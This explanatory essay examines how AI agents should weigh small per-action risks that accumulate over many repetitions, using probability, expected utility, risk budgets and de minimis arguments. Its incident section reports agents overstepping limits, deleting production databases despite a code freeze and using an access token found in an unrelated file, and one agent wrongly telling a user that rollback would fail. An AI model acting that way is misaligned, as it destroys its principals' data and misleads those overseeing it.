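# How autonomous agents should weigh tail risk that accumulates across repeated routine actions

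## What is accumulated tail risk, and where do AI agents meet it?

Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely but very large loss. It accumulates when someone repeats an action that almost never goes wrong but does great damage when it does. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software. They face accumulated tail risk because they can perform the same kind of action thousands of times with nobody watching each one.

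Suppose an agent deletes expired customer records for a company. Almost every deletion is harmless, but on average one in 100,000 removes something the company needed, and the company loses $1 million. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that bears its losses. The probability that a single action causes the failure is the per-action failure probability, or p, which is 0.00001 in this example. A catastrophe is a failure whose loss the principal cannot make good in the ordinary course of operations. A bank could absorb a $1 million loss, but a ten-person firm probably could not.

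### How small chances add up

The agent gets through one deletion safely with probability 1 − p, or 0.99999. Suppose the deletions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. Then the chances multiply, and all of n deletions go safely with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one goes wrong. The chance of at least one failure in a series of actions is the cumulative probability:

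1 − (1 − p)^n

| Deletions (n) | Average number of failures (np) | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95.0% |

At 1,000 deletions a day, the agent reaches the 63% row in 100 days. The chance of at least one failure passes 50% at about 69,300 deletions, on day 70. The risk of each deletion stays the same throughout, so even after 99,999 safe deletions, the next one still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. The cumulative probability applies to the whole series, as calculated before the first deletion.

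When np is small, the cumulative probability is close to np, so 1,000 deletions at 1 in 100,000 give about 1 in 100. This approximation is always too high, by a proportion of roughly np/2 while np is small, which is half a percent at 1,000 deletions and about 5% at 10,000. By 100,000 it is no longer a useful estimate, because it gives 100% when the true probability is 63%. It is too high because np is the expected number of failures, and a series can contain more than one. Over 100,000 independent deletions the company can expect one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

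Independence is a strong assumption for one program that runs the same code each time. The union bound, a result from probability theory, does not require it. Under this bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the failures depend on each other. For two events, the chance that at least one happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both happen. The subtracted part cannot be negative, so the chance cannot exceed the sum, and adding events one at a time extends the result to any number of them. For 10,000 deletions, the upper bound is 10%.

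The bound also works for a mix of actions. If 9,900 of the 10,000 deletions carry the usual p and the other 100 touch a riskier table at 1 in 10,000 each, the two groups contribute 9.9% and 1%, so the chance of any failure is at most 10.9%. The true chance can be far lower. If one hidden fault made all 10,000 ordinary deletions fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure would be only 0.001%, though a failure could then do much more damage. Once the separate chances add up to 100% or more, the bound gives no information.

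### What a failure costs

A probability by itself leaves out the size of the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. An American study of nuclear reactor safety introduced the second meaning to risk analysis in 1975, and it is now standard in many disciplines. When severity is measured in money, the product is the expected loss. For one deletion that is 0.00001 × $1 million, or $10. If each failure costs the same $1 million, expected losses add exactly, whether or not the failures are independent. A thousand deletions therefore have an expected loss of $10,000, and 100,000 have an expected loss of $1 million.

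Each deletion loses the company either nothing or $1 million, though, never the $10 average. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, accounts for this variation by replacing dollars with utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person concerned. The chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the products, and takes the option with the highest total. A risk-neutral principal, who values a gamble at its average outcome, would pay up to $10 to make one deletion perfectly safe. A risk-averse principal, who values a gamble at less than its average because outcomes vary, would pay more. If a firm owns $1.1 million, for example, a failure would leave it with $100,000. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, a common textbook choice under which every halving of wealth lowers utility by the same amount,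 it would pay up to about $26 to make each deletion safe. It would pay more than the risk-neutral principal for the same probability and dollar loss because it gives more weight to being nearly ruined.

Backups, refunds and other recovery may also reduce the $1 million loss, and what remains is called the residual loss. If the company keeps a separate copy of its records and can restore them for $20,000 in downtime and staff time, p does not change, but the expected loss per deletion falls from $10 to 20 cents. If that backup turns out to be unusable one time in twenty, the expected loss is 69 cents, 50 of which come from the rare case in which the deletion and the restore both go wrong. Over 100,000 independent deletions, the company still has a nearly 5% chance of losing the full $1 million at least once.

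Reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings as well as the action. A delete command that is a nuisance on a system with a tested backup may be a catastrophe on a system without one.

### Where agents meet it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and the researchers could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. The sample also covers only one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, which makes the data old for this technology.

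Even so, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions. If each carried the record-deleting agent's failure probability p, independently, the chance of at least one failure among them would be nearly 8%, though that risk would be spread over thousands of customers. The share of actions that are irreversible also doesn't measure the share that are dangerous. No one can recall an email to a customer, but most such emails do no harm, while wiping a database might be counted as reversible because someone trusts the backup.

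Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. The researchers suggest that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were still watching. But they no longer checked every action beforehand, and a deletion can finish in seconds, before a user has time to interrupt it.

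In three incidents an agent on an ordinary programming job deleted a production database, the live data that a business and its customers use.

The first was at Replit, an online platform for building software, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days instructing Replit's agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent deleted the records even though he had told it to freeze the code. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the loss to 18 July. Beatrice Nolan of Fortune (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

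The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback also reverts changes to the database. The data was recovered, though Fortune reported that Lemkin did it by hand and Fast Company credited Replit. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data that could be restored.

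The DataTalks.Club deletion happened on 26 February 2026 and became public in March, when Alexey Grigorev described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Terraform builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" that lists what already exists. The file was on his old computer, and without it Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create duplicates of systems already running.

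Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over the old state file, which the agent unpacked and used to replace the current one. The agent then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish, and Grigorev let it run the command. With the old file in place, the command applied to the real course platform and removed its database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automatic snapshots. AWS support found one that did not appear in Grigorev's console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in a single table. Grigorev was left with a day's outage and a support plan that added about 10% to the bill. The agent had earlier advised keeping the two projects' infrastructure separate, but Grigorev had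 combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a test version of the product. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command deleted the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups. Rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car.

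Railway recovered the deleted data, according to a 27 April post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, which Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduced. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed for Railway that the customer was "back up with all their data". Techzine had earlier reported that the newest restore point was months old and that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, and Crane had begun rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. It has since changed its interface so that a deletion of this kind can be undone for 48 hours.

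Recovery did not change p, but it reduced the loss from months of bookings to a few days of disruption. Crane could hardly have counted on recovery beforehand. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface, and a staff member replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside the database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received, and was told that the snapshot safeguard applied to deleted volumes, which were a different kind of event.

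Two cases from the second half of 2026 follow a similar pattern, though the evidence for them is thinner. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post from July about an agent that was reworking a website's comparison pages. According to the post, the agent told a database tool to use the live database as its scratch copy, and the tool wiped all 22 tables. Backups restored only part of the data. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and lost a syllabus and a year of other notes, all of which he restored from Dropbox's version history.

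The most damaging of these later cases is also the one in which an AI agent's role is most doubtful. The producers of a Swedish television show lost the finished edit of a season in the autumn, the backup failed, and they had to start again from the raw footage. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at hundreds of days of work and reported that the premiere had been postponed from 22 November to 2027. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

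These incidents show what kind of failure an agent can cause on a routine job, but not how often such failures happen. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a catalogue by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, but calculating a rate also requires the number of actions that could have failed. The 1 in 100,000 figure for the record-deleting agent is an assumption, chosen for its round numbers, and the incidents are not evidence for or against it.

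## When does the number of repetitions change the right choice?

Suppose each deletion saves the company $20 in storage and compliance costs, while the chance of failure stays at 1 in 100,000 and the loss at $1 million. Whether the agent should treat one of 10,000 deletions differently from a one-off deletion depends on how a failure affects the rest of the work and whether the deletions share anything, such as a backup or a limit on total risk. If they share nothing and the work continues after a failure, a risk-neutral principal can ignore the number of deletions.

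### When losses add up and the work carries on

If a deletion has benefit b and probability p of causing a loss L, it gains the company b − pL on average, which here is $20 − $10 = $10. The average gain from n deletions is n(b − pL), so n changes the size of the total but cannot turn a gain into a loss. The agent should therefore delete whenever b exceeds pL, whether it has one record to delete or 300,000. Over 300,000 independent deletions, the company has a 95% chance of at least one failure, but its $6 million in benefits exceeds its expected losses by $3 million. If each deletion saved only $8, the company would lose an average of $2 per deletion, regardless of the number of deletions.

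The same reasoning applies to a per-action check, a precaution that the company pays for every time, such as a dry run or a human approval. If the check cuts the failure probability from p to q, it saves (p − q)L per deletion. If q is 1 in a million, the saving is $9, so a reviewer who costs $60 an hour could spend up to nine minutes on each deletion. The number of deletions doesn't affect this choice either, because both the cost and the saving recur with each one.

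The check is worth $9 only if the agent would otherwise go ahead without it. If a deletion saved only $5, the agent should skip it without a check, because the expected loss is $10. The check reduces the expected loss to $1, so the deletion gains $4 before the cost of checking, and the company should pay at most that much for the check.

A one-off safeguard is paid for once and protects every later action. It is worth up to n(p − q)L, so n affects whether it is worth buying. With the same p and q, the safeguard is worth $90 over ten deletions and $90,000 over 10,000. At a price of $30,000, it pays for itself after 3,334 deletions, which the agent reaches on its fourth day at 1,000 a day. An isolated backup reduces the loss instead of the probability, but the arithmetic is the same. The imperfect backup described earlier cuts the expected loss per deletion from $10 to 69 cents.

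The length of the series can also determine which precaution to buy. Suppose the check costs $2 per deletion and the backup costs $30,000. With the check, each deletion costs the company $3 on average, $2 for checking and $1 in remaining expected loss. With the backup, the company pays the initial $30,000 and each deletion adds 69 cents in expected loss. The backup becomes cheaper after about 13,000 deletions. Buying both would waste money, because a failure costs only $69,000 on average with the backup in place, so each $2 check would reduce the expected loss by just 62 cents.

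Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses similar arithmetic for some industrial hazards, with a margin in favour of safety. A firm must take a precaution unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's approach from the UK pipeline operators' association, UKOPA, gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £8,200. Multiplying by ten to allow for gross disproportion gives a reasonable spending limit of about £82,000. If the plant had only five years left, the limit would be £16,400.

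UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), where ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", uses invented figures to compare a recurring precaution with a one-off one. Extra patrols along a suburban pipeline cost £2,700 a year. Protective slabs cost £125,000 once, or £3,125 a year when spread over 40 years. The guide divides the cost of preventing one death by an official value of £2.5 million, and recommends treating a ratio above ten as grossly disproportionate. The ratio is 4.1 for the patrols and 3.4 for the slabs, so the operator cannot reject either on cost. If the pipeline had only ten years left, the slabs' ratio would rise to 13.7 and the operator could reject them, while the patrols' ratio would stay at 4.1.

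### When a failure ends the series

A failure may also put an end to the work, for example because the company shuts the agent down or goes bankrupt. Let V be the value of the work that remains after the current deletion. If the agent skips the deletion, it keeps V. If it goes ahead, it gains b and keeps V with probability 1 − p, and loses L with probability p, so the average result is:

(1 − p)(b + V) − pL

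This is better than V when:

(1 − p)b > p(L + V)

With a failure, the company now loses L plus V, the value of the work the agent would have gone on to do. V shrinks as the agent works, and so does the smallest benefit that justifies a deletion, so the agent should be most cautious at the start.

Suppose that m deletions remain, each worth b = $20. Each adds an average of g = (1 − p)b − pL, or just under $10, but only if the agent reaches it without a failure. The expected total from the remaining deletions is therefore V = g[1 − (1 − p)^m]/p.

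| Deletions remaining after this one | Value of remaining work (V) | Smallest benefit that justifies this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 1,000 | $9,950 | $10.10 |
| 10,000 | $95,161 | $10.95 |
| 100,000 | $632,110 | $16.32 |
| 300,000 | $950,195 | $19.50 |

The required benefit never quite reaches $20, however long the series, so if all the deletions are alike, the agent should go ahead with every one. Skipping a deletion protects only the agent's chance to make later deletions, each worth no more than the one skipped.

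The number of actions remaining matters when the current action is worse than those that follow. A deletion that saves $15 is worth doing by itself, since its expected loss is $10. But if more than about 69,300 ordinary deletions remain, the agent should not risk them for $15. In a series of 100,000, it should leave the $15 deletion until at least 30,700 of the others are done, and preferably until last.

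V also includes any other work that the failure would end. If the same agent handles $5 million worth of other tasks, and the company would shut it down after a failure, a deletion has to save about $60 to be worthwhile. The agent should skip deletions that save $20 until the remaining work is worth about $1 million. As a rough guide, V matters when it is comparable with L. The required benefit rises by 1% if V is one hundredth of L, and doubles if V equals L.

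The value of a per-action check now also depends on the length of the series. Checking a single deletion is worth (p − q)(L + V + b), because the check protects the remaining work as well as the records. In a series of 100,000 deletions, the check is worth $14.69 on the first, assuming the later ones go unchecked, and about $9 on the last.

Economists and mathematicians have studied the same structure using models of criminals who risk arrest. *Optimal Pilfering Policies for Dynamic Continuous Thieves* considers a thief who wants to maximize expected profit over a limited lifetime and whose punishment continues after arrest. The best policy is to steal nothing while young and then as much as possible towards the end of life, when the punishment can't last long.

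The pattern reverses if a failure destroys past gains instead of future ones. In a problem from *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop a repeated gamble, a burglar forfeits all the accumulated loot if caught. Suppose the burglar has loot S, takes μ on average from each burglary and gets away with probability β. One more burglary leaves β(S + μ) on average, which is no more than S once S reaches βμ/(1 − β), so the burglar should stop there. Looking one burglary ahead is enough because the loot never shrinks before an arrest, so once it is large enough to justify stopping, it stays large enough. A 2016 post for students working on the same exercise, *burglar problem*, confirms the threshold for one common distribution of hauls.

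With $20 hauls and a 1 in 100,000 chance of arrest, the burglar should retire at about $2 million, after roughly 100,000 burglaries. An extra $1 million fine on arrest would lower that to about $1 million. An agent building a valuable dataset may be in the burglar's position, since each day's work increases what one bad deletion could destroy. It should become more careful as the dataset grows, or the company should start backing it up.

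### When the principal limits the total risk

A ten-person firm that couldn't survive a $1 million loss may not want to rely on averages. It can instead set a ceiling D on the chance of any failure over a period, say 1% a year. By the union bound, the agent stays within the ceiling as long as the failure probabilities of its actions add up to no more than D. The ceiling then works as a risk budget, and each action uses up part of it. A 1% budget covers 1,000 of the usual deletions. If the firm knew that the deletions were independent, the exact formula would allow only five more.

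The agent now has to choose which actions to spend the budget on. Suppose the firm has these deletions waiting:

| Records | Number waiting | Benefit each (b) | Failure probability each (p) | Budget needed for all | Benefit per unit of risk (b/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old logs | 2,000 | $5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | $5 million |
| Customer records | 600 | $20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | $2 million |
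| Billing records | 100 | $150 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | $1.5 million |

Doing all the deletions would carry a 1.8% risk, which exceeds the 1% budget. If the agent starts with the deletions that have the largest benefits, it deletes the 100 billing records, uses the whole budget and gains $15,000. If it ranks the deletions by benefit per unit of risk, it deletes all the logs, all the customer records and 20 billing records. This also uses the whole budget, but gains $25,000. No swap can improve on this, because any replacement would earn no more for the same risk.

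The budget amounts to a price, λ, on risk. The agent should act only when b exceeds λp, or equivalently when b/p exceeds λ. The firm raises λ until the total risk of the accepted actions fits the budget. Here λ is $1.5 million, which is the benefit per unit of risk of the last deletions accepted. Loosening the ceiling by 0.01 percentage points would allow one more billing deletion, worth $150.

The firm can use this price to check whether its limit makes sense. A 1% limit implies that a failure costs $1.5 million. If the owners believe a failure would destroy a business worth $4 million, they should tighten the limit. If λ is below the actual loss L, the limit is too loose to matter, and the agent should still refuse any action whose benefit is less than pL.

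The number of repetitions can change the right choice because it changes the price of risk, λ. If 12,000 old logs were waiting instead of 2,000, the logs alone would exhaust the budget and λ would rise to $5 million. For a customer record with a $20 benefit, the risk would then be priced at $50, so the agent should leave the record, even though neither its benefit nor its danger has changed.

Engineers have used this method to plan for spacecraft. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) starts with a limit on the chance of any failure during a manoeuvre. It replaces this with a limit on the sum of the risks at each step, then adds a penalty λ for each failure to the objective that the planner minimises. The algorithm finds the best plan for a trial value of λ, adds up that plan's risk and adjusts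 λ, typically settling within 10 to 30 rounds. Mission managers usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure rather than a penalty they have to name. For the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, ground staff decided whether to correct the course before entry by checking whether the chance of a safe landing was above 91% and 96% respectively.

Ono and colleagues note that if failures at different steps are independent, summing the risks overstates the total only by an amount on the order of D squared, which is small for the low limits planners normally use. If failures tend to happen together, the agent may turn down work it could have done within the ceiling.

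Ranking by b/p can also go wrong when single actions take up a large part of the budget. Suppose one database migration gains $12,000 at a risk of 0.6%, and two others gain $9,500 each at 0.5%. The first has the best ratio, but choosing it leaves too little of the 1% budget for either of the others. Those two together would fit the budget and gain $19,000. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes this limitation of pricing in general. Any solution the method finds is optimal, but it does not find one for every problem. With thousands of small actions, the leftover budget is usually too small to matter.

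A firm that could survive one failure but not two can run a much longer series of deletions. If failures are independent, the chance of two or more reaches 1% only after nearly 15,000 deletions, compared with 1,005 for the chance of at least one. The higher limit holds only if failures are independent, because a single hidden fault could cause both. Software can apply such prices automatically, and *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes doing so with a toll on each agent action that draws on a fixed reserve.

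### Two mistakes about repetition

A long run of safe actions does not make the next one more dangerous, though a risk budget can give that impression. After 900 safe deletions under a 1% ceiling, the agent has only 0.1 percentage points of its budget left, but the next deletion is no riskier than the first. The safe record may even be evidence that p is lower than the company thought. The agent still stops at 1,000 because the principal set the limit for the whole series in advance. If it restarted the budget after every safe batch, the limit would not cap the total risk, and ten batches of 1,000 would carry a 9.5% chance of failure.

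When a failure would end the series, an agent that believes its luck gets used up will also be most careful at the wrong time, at the end instead of the beginning.

The opposite mistake is to treat each action as riskless because its p is small. Suppose a deletion saves $6 but carries an expected loss of $10. An agent that rounds the risk down to zero will make 10,000 deletions for $60,000 in benefits and $100,000 in expected losses. If each deletion saved $20, the agent would make the right choice, but only because the benefit happens to exceed the loss it ignored. The mistake is harder to notice under a shared budget, because every action may look acceptable alone. In experiments on groups of agents, *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) found that separate checks approved every action even when the actions together exceeded the total limit by up to 48 times.

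### Bets that multiply wealth

So far each deletion has added or subtracted a fixed number of dollars. Investments usually multiply wealth instead, which changes the effect of repetition. For example, a coin toss might raise a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cut it by 40% on tails. The gambler gains 5% per toss on average, but one head and one tail leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, a 10% loss. If the gambler starts with $100, the average wealth after 100 tosses is about $13,150, while the median is 52 cents. A few very lucky sequences account for almost all of the average.

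The gambler can avoid this by staking only part of the money. The Kelly criterion is to choose the stake that gives the highest average logarithm of wealth, which is also the stake with the highest long-run growth rate. For a stake equal to a fraction f of wealth, the average growth in the logarithm is:

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

The long-run growth rate is highest at f = 0.25. A gambler who stakes a quarter of their money each time grows the total by about 0.6% per toss, and the median result after 100 tosses is $186. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived this way of choosing a stake from communication theory. He imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable channel, and showed that at fair odds the gambler's maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

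Under this criterion, whether the record-deleting agent should go ahead depends on the company's wealth. The earlier firm with $1.1 million would pay about $26 to make a deletion safe, so it should turn down a deletion with a benefit of $20. The deletion becomes worthwhile only if the firm has more than about $1.255 million. A firm with exactly $1 million should refuse at any probability of loss above zero, even one in a trillion, because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity. Few businesses could operate if they followed this rule literally.

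The economist Paul Samuelson objected to using the Kelly criterion as a general rule. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big though years*, published in 1979, he accepted that someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer over a long enough series of bets than someone with a different taste for risk. But a strategy can come out ahead most of the time without offering the best range of outcomes. Someone more cautious than the criterion implies may reasonably give up growth to avoid bad results, however long the series. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba lists advantages such as the highest median wealth and the shortest time to reach large goals, but warns that the criterion can call for extremely large bets when the odds look favourable.

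The physicist Ole Peters has turned the difference between the average and the typical gambler into a criticism of economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average over all possible outcomes, and wealth in the coin game is not ergodic. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), Peters argues that accounting for this resolves many puzzles in economic theory. The resulting approach, ergodicity economics, is to maximise the growth rate that one person experiences over time. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Alexander Adamou relate this to expected utility theory by deriving the utility function from the way wealth changes. Utility is wealth itself if gains and losses add, and the logarithm of wealth if they multiply.

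Economists reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory weights the possible outcomes of a choice by their probabilities, which makes sense even for a choice made only once. A risk-averse utility function already explains why a person might refuse to stake everything on the coin. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticised Peters's argument in the journal that had published it. Alexis Akira Toda was harsher in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023). Toda interprets the approach as growth-rate maximisation under another name, and notes that Peters himself credited the geometric mean to Kelly and described his own contribution as modest. Bouchaud and Farmer, in *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, share some of Peters's concern but do not accept all of his criticism.

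The economists have the stronger theoretical case, because how wealth changes cannot by itself determine how much risk a person should accept. Peters's warning still matters to anyone who repeatedly reinvests most of their wealth, since a bet with a positive average return can ruin nearly everyone who keeps taking it. For the record-deleting agent, the choice of theory matters mainly when the possible loss is a large share of the principal's wealth. A firm with $100 million and logarithmic utility would pay up to $10.05 to avoid the risk of one deletion, which is almost the same as the expected loss of $10.

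## May an agent ignore risks below a threshold?

The de minimis principle allows a decision maker to ignore a risk that is small enough. Its name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The cutoff, or de minimis threshold, is usually a probability, though some versions use an expected loss. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) gives the example of a cook who is missing an ingredient and thinks of driving to the shops. The cook will consider the time and effort, but probably not the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way.

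Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A company that compares a deletion's expected loss of $10 with its benefit of $20 and goes ahead has accepted the risk. If it had ignored the risk, it would not have made the comparison.

Agents with limited time and knowledge have good reason to want a threshold below which they can ignore risks. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that human minds cannot cope with all the uncertainty in a complex situation, so people simplify it into probabilities or plain beliefs. An AI agent has the same problem. Before deleting one record, it could check whether the system clock is wrong, whether a court has ordered the company to keep the record, or whether another program still needs it. It could keep adding checks until they took more effort than the deletion saved.

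### A threshold for each deletion

Suppose the company tells its agent to ignore any failure with a probability below 1 in 10,000 per action. The record-deleting agent's p is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the threshold, so the agent ignores the risk every time. At 1,000 deletions a day, it makes 365,000 in a year, with a 97% chance of at least one failure and an expected loss of $3.65 million. Like the earlier agent that rounded its risk down to zero, it would keep deleting records however little each deletion saved, and it would refuse to pay a cent for a check that removed the risk.

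The agent would still ignore the risk if p were higher, at just under 1 in 10,000, and the chance of at least one failure would then reach 99% on day 47.

Setting the threshold in dollars doesn't help, because an agent that ignores expected losses below $50 will ignore an expected loss of $10 on each of its 365,000 deletions a year. Lowering a probability threshold leaves the same problem at a larger scale. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the agent would ignore a failure probability of 1 in 2 million. A thousand copies of the agent working at the same pace would make 365 million deletions a year and cause about 180 failures.

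### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no choice of threshold can solve this. Their argument runs as follows.

1. No single threshold suits every context. A 1 in a trillion lifetime chance of death sounds negligible, but in a population of 10^20 people it would kill about 100 million. The threshold must therefore depend on how many people the risk affects.
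2. The decision maker must then apply the threshold either locally, to each small group or decision, or globally, to the whole population over time.
3. A decision maker who applies it locally may ignore the risk to every group even though, across all the groups, someone is almost certain to die. A sure death is not a trifle.
4. A decision maker who applies it globally needs to know far too much. A regulator judging a new chemical would have to consider its long-run effects together with those of other chemicals that people may introduce later.
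5. A decision maker who may choose freely between the two will get contradictory answers about the same risk.

They conclude that the principle has no place in rational decision making because it either leads agents to ignore risks that matter or requires the kind of analysis it was meant to avoid.

The record-deleting agent clearly shows the local failure. The claim that nobody can apply the principle globally is less convincing here, because a company can count deletions in a log and reasonably estimate next year's number. That is much easier than predicting every chemical a population will be exposed to. The company would still have trouble listing everything else that could go wrong, and its count would have to include other agents doing the same work.

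Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical, except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule ranks the paints as equally good, although the paint without the chemical is at least as good in every possible situation and better in one. An agent following the rule would make the same mistake with two delete commands that were identical except that one kept a recoverable copy for 30 days. If the risk of needing the copy were below the threshold, the agent would have no reason to prefer the safer command.

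Risk analysts nevertheless use the de minimis principle widely. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend it as a useful way to handle risk in practice. They point out that the debate has mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, while other accounts also consider uncertainty. This suggests that an analyst may ignore a risk only if its probability is low and the knowledge behind that estimate is strong.

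In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded by clarifying their argument about local and global use. They had already considered differences in knowledge in their original paper. Equal probability estimates can rest on different evidence. For example, someone may give heads a 50% chance because they know the coin is fair, or because they know it has either two heads or two tails but not which. A threshold that applied only to well-supported estimates would still face the dilemma wherever it applied.

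Knowing a small probability precisely does not make it safe to ignore when the risk accumulates. If a company knew from excellent data that each deletion had exactly a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, 365,000 deletions would still carry a 97% chance of at least one failure. Testing how well the probability is known is still useful, because it would stop the agent from treating a risk as small merely because nobody had measured it.

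### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith agrees that a probability threshold fails, but wants to keep some way of ignoring remote possibilities. Suppose a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if the person refuses. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real and would kill several billion people, refusing would kill several people on average. Expected utility theory then requires handing over the wallet, but Smith thinks it is reasonable to refuse.

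A probability threshold gives that answer, but it makes decisions depend on how someone describes the outcomes. In Smith's example, a homeowner wants to drill into a wall and knows that one in 10,000 similar houses contains asbestos, which is blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner must consider asbestos but may ignore blue and brown asbestos separately, because each has a chance of 1 in 20,000. The record-deleting agent could get any failure below its threshold in the same way, by treating lost invoices, lost contracts and lost tax records as separate outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also objects that ignoring improbable states makes choices depend on how the chooser divides up the possibilities.

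Smith's other objection concerns lotteries. Suppose an executioner will kill an innocent person if someone draws the one marked ticket from a barrel. With enough tickets in the barrel, the chance of death falls below any threshold, yet it would be wrong to ignore it.

Smith therefore proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, whatever their probability. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes can take an hour only if something interferes, such as a breakdown or a blocked road. A poker opponent's better hand needs no such explanation, because it is just luck. Smith calls this measure normic risk, which is higher the less explanation an outcome needs. A fatal crash on a short drive has a low normic risk, because it requires something like brake failure or a person running into the road. Drawing the marked ticket has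 the highest possible normic risk, because that ticket needs no more explanation than any other.

To make this precise, Smith gives every outcome a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal outcomes. The decision maker discards outcomes above a chosen degree, adjusts the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one, and calculates expected utility as usual. For two outcomes X and Y, the rule is:

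abnormality of (X or Y) = the lower of the abnormality of X and the abnormality of Y

This solves the asbestos problem. If "blue or brown asbestos" is normal enough to matter, then at least one of the two colours is normal enough on its own, so the homeowner cannot dismiss the whole risk by dividing it by colour.

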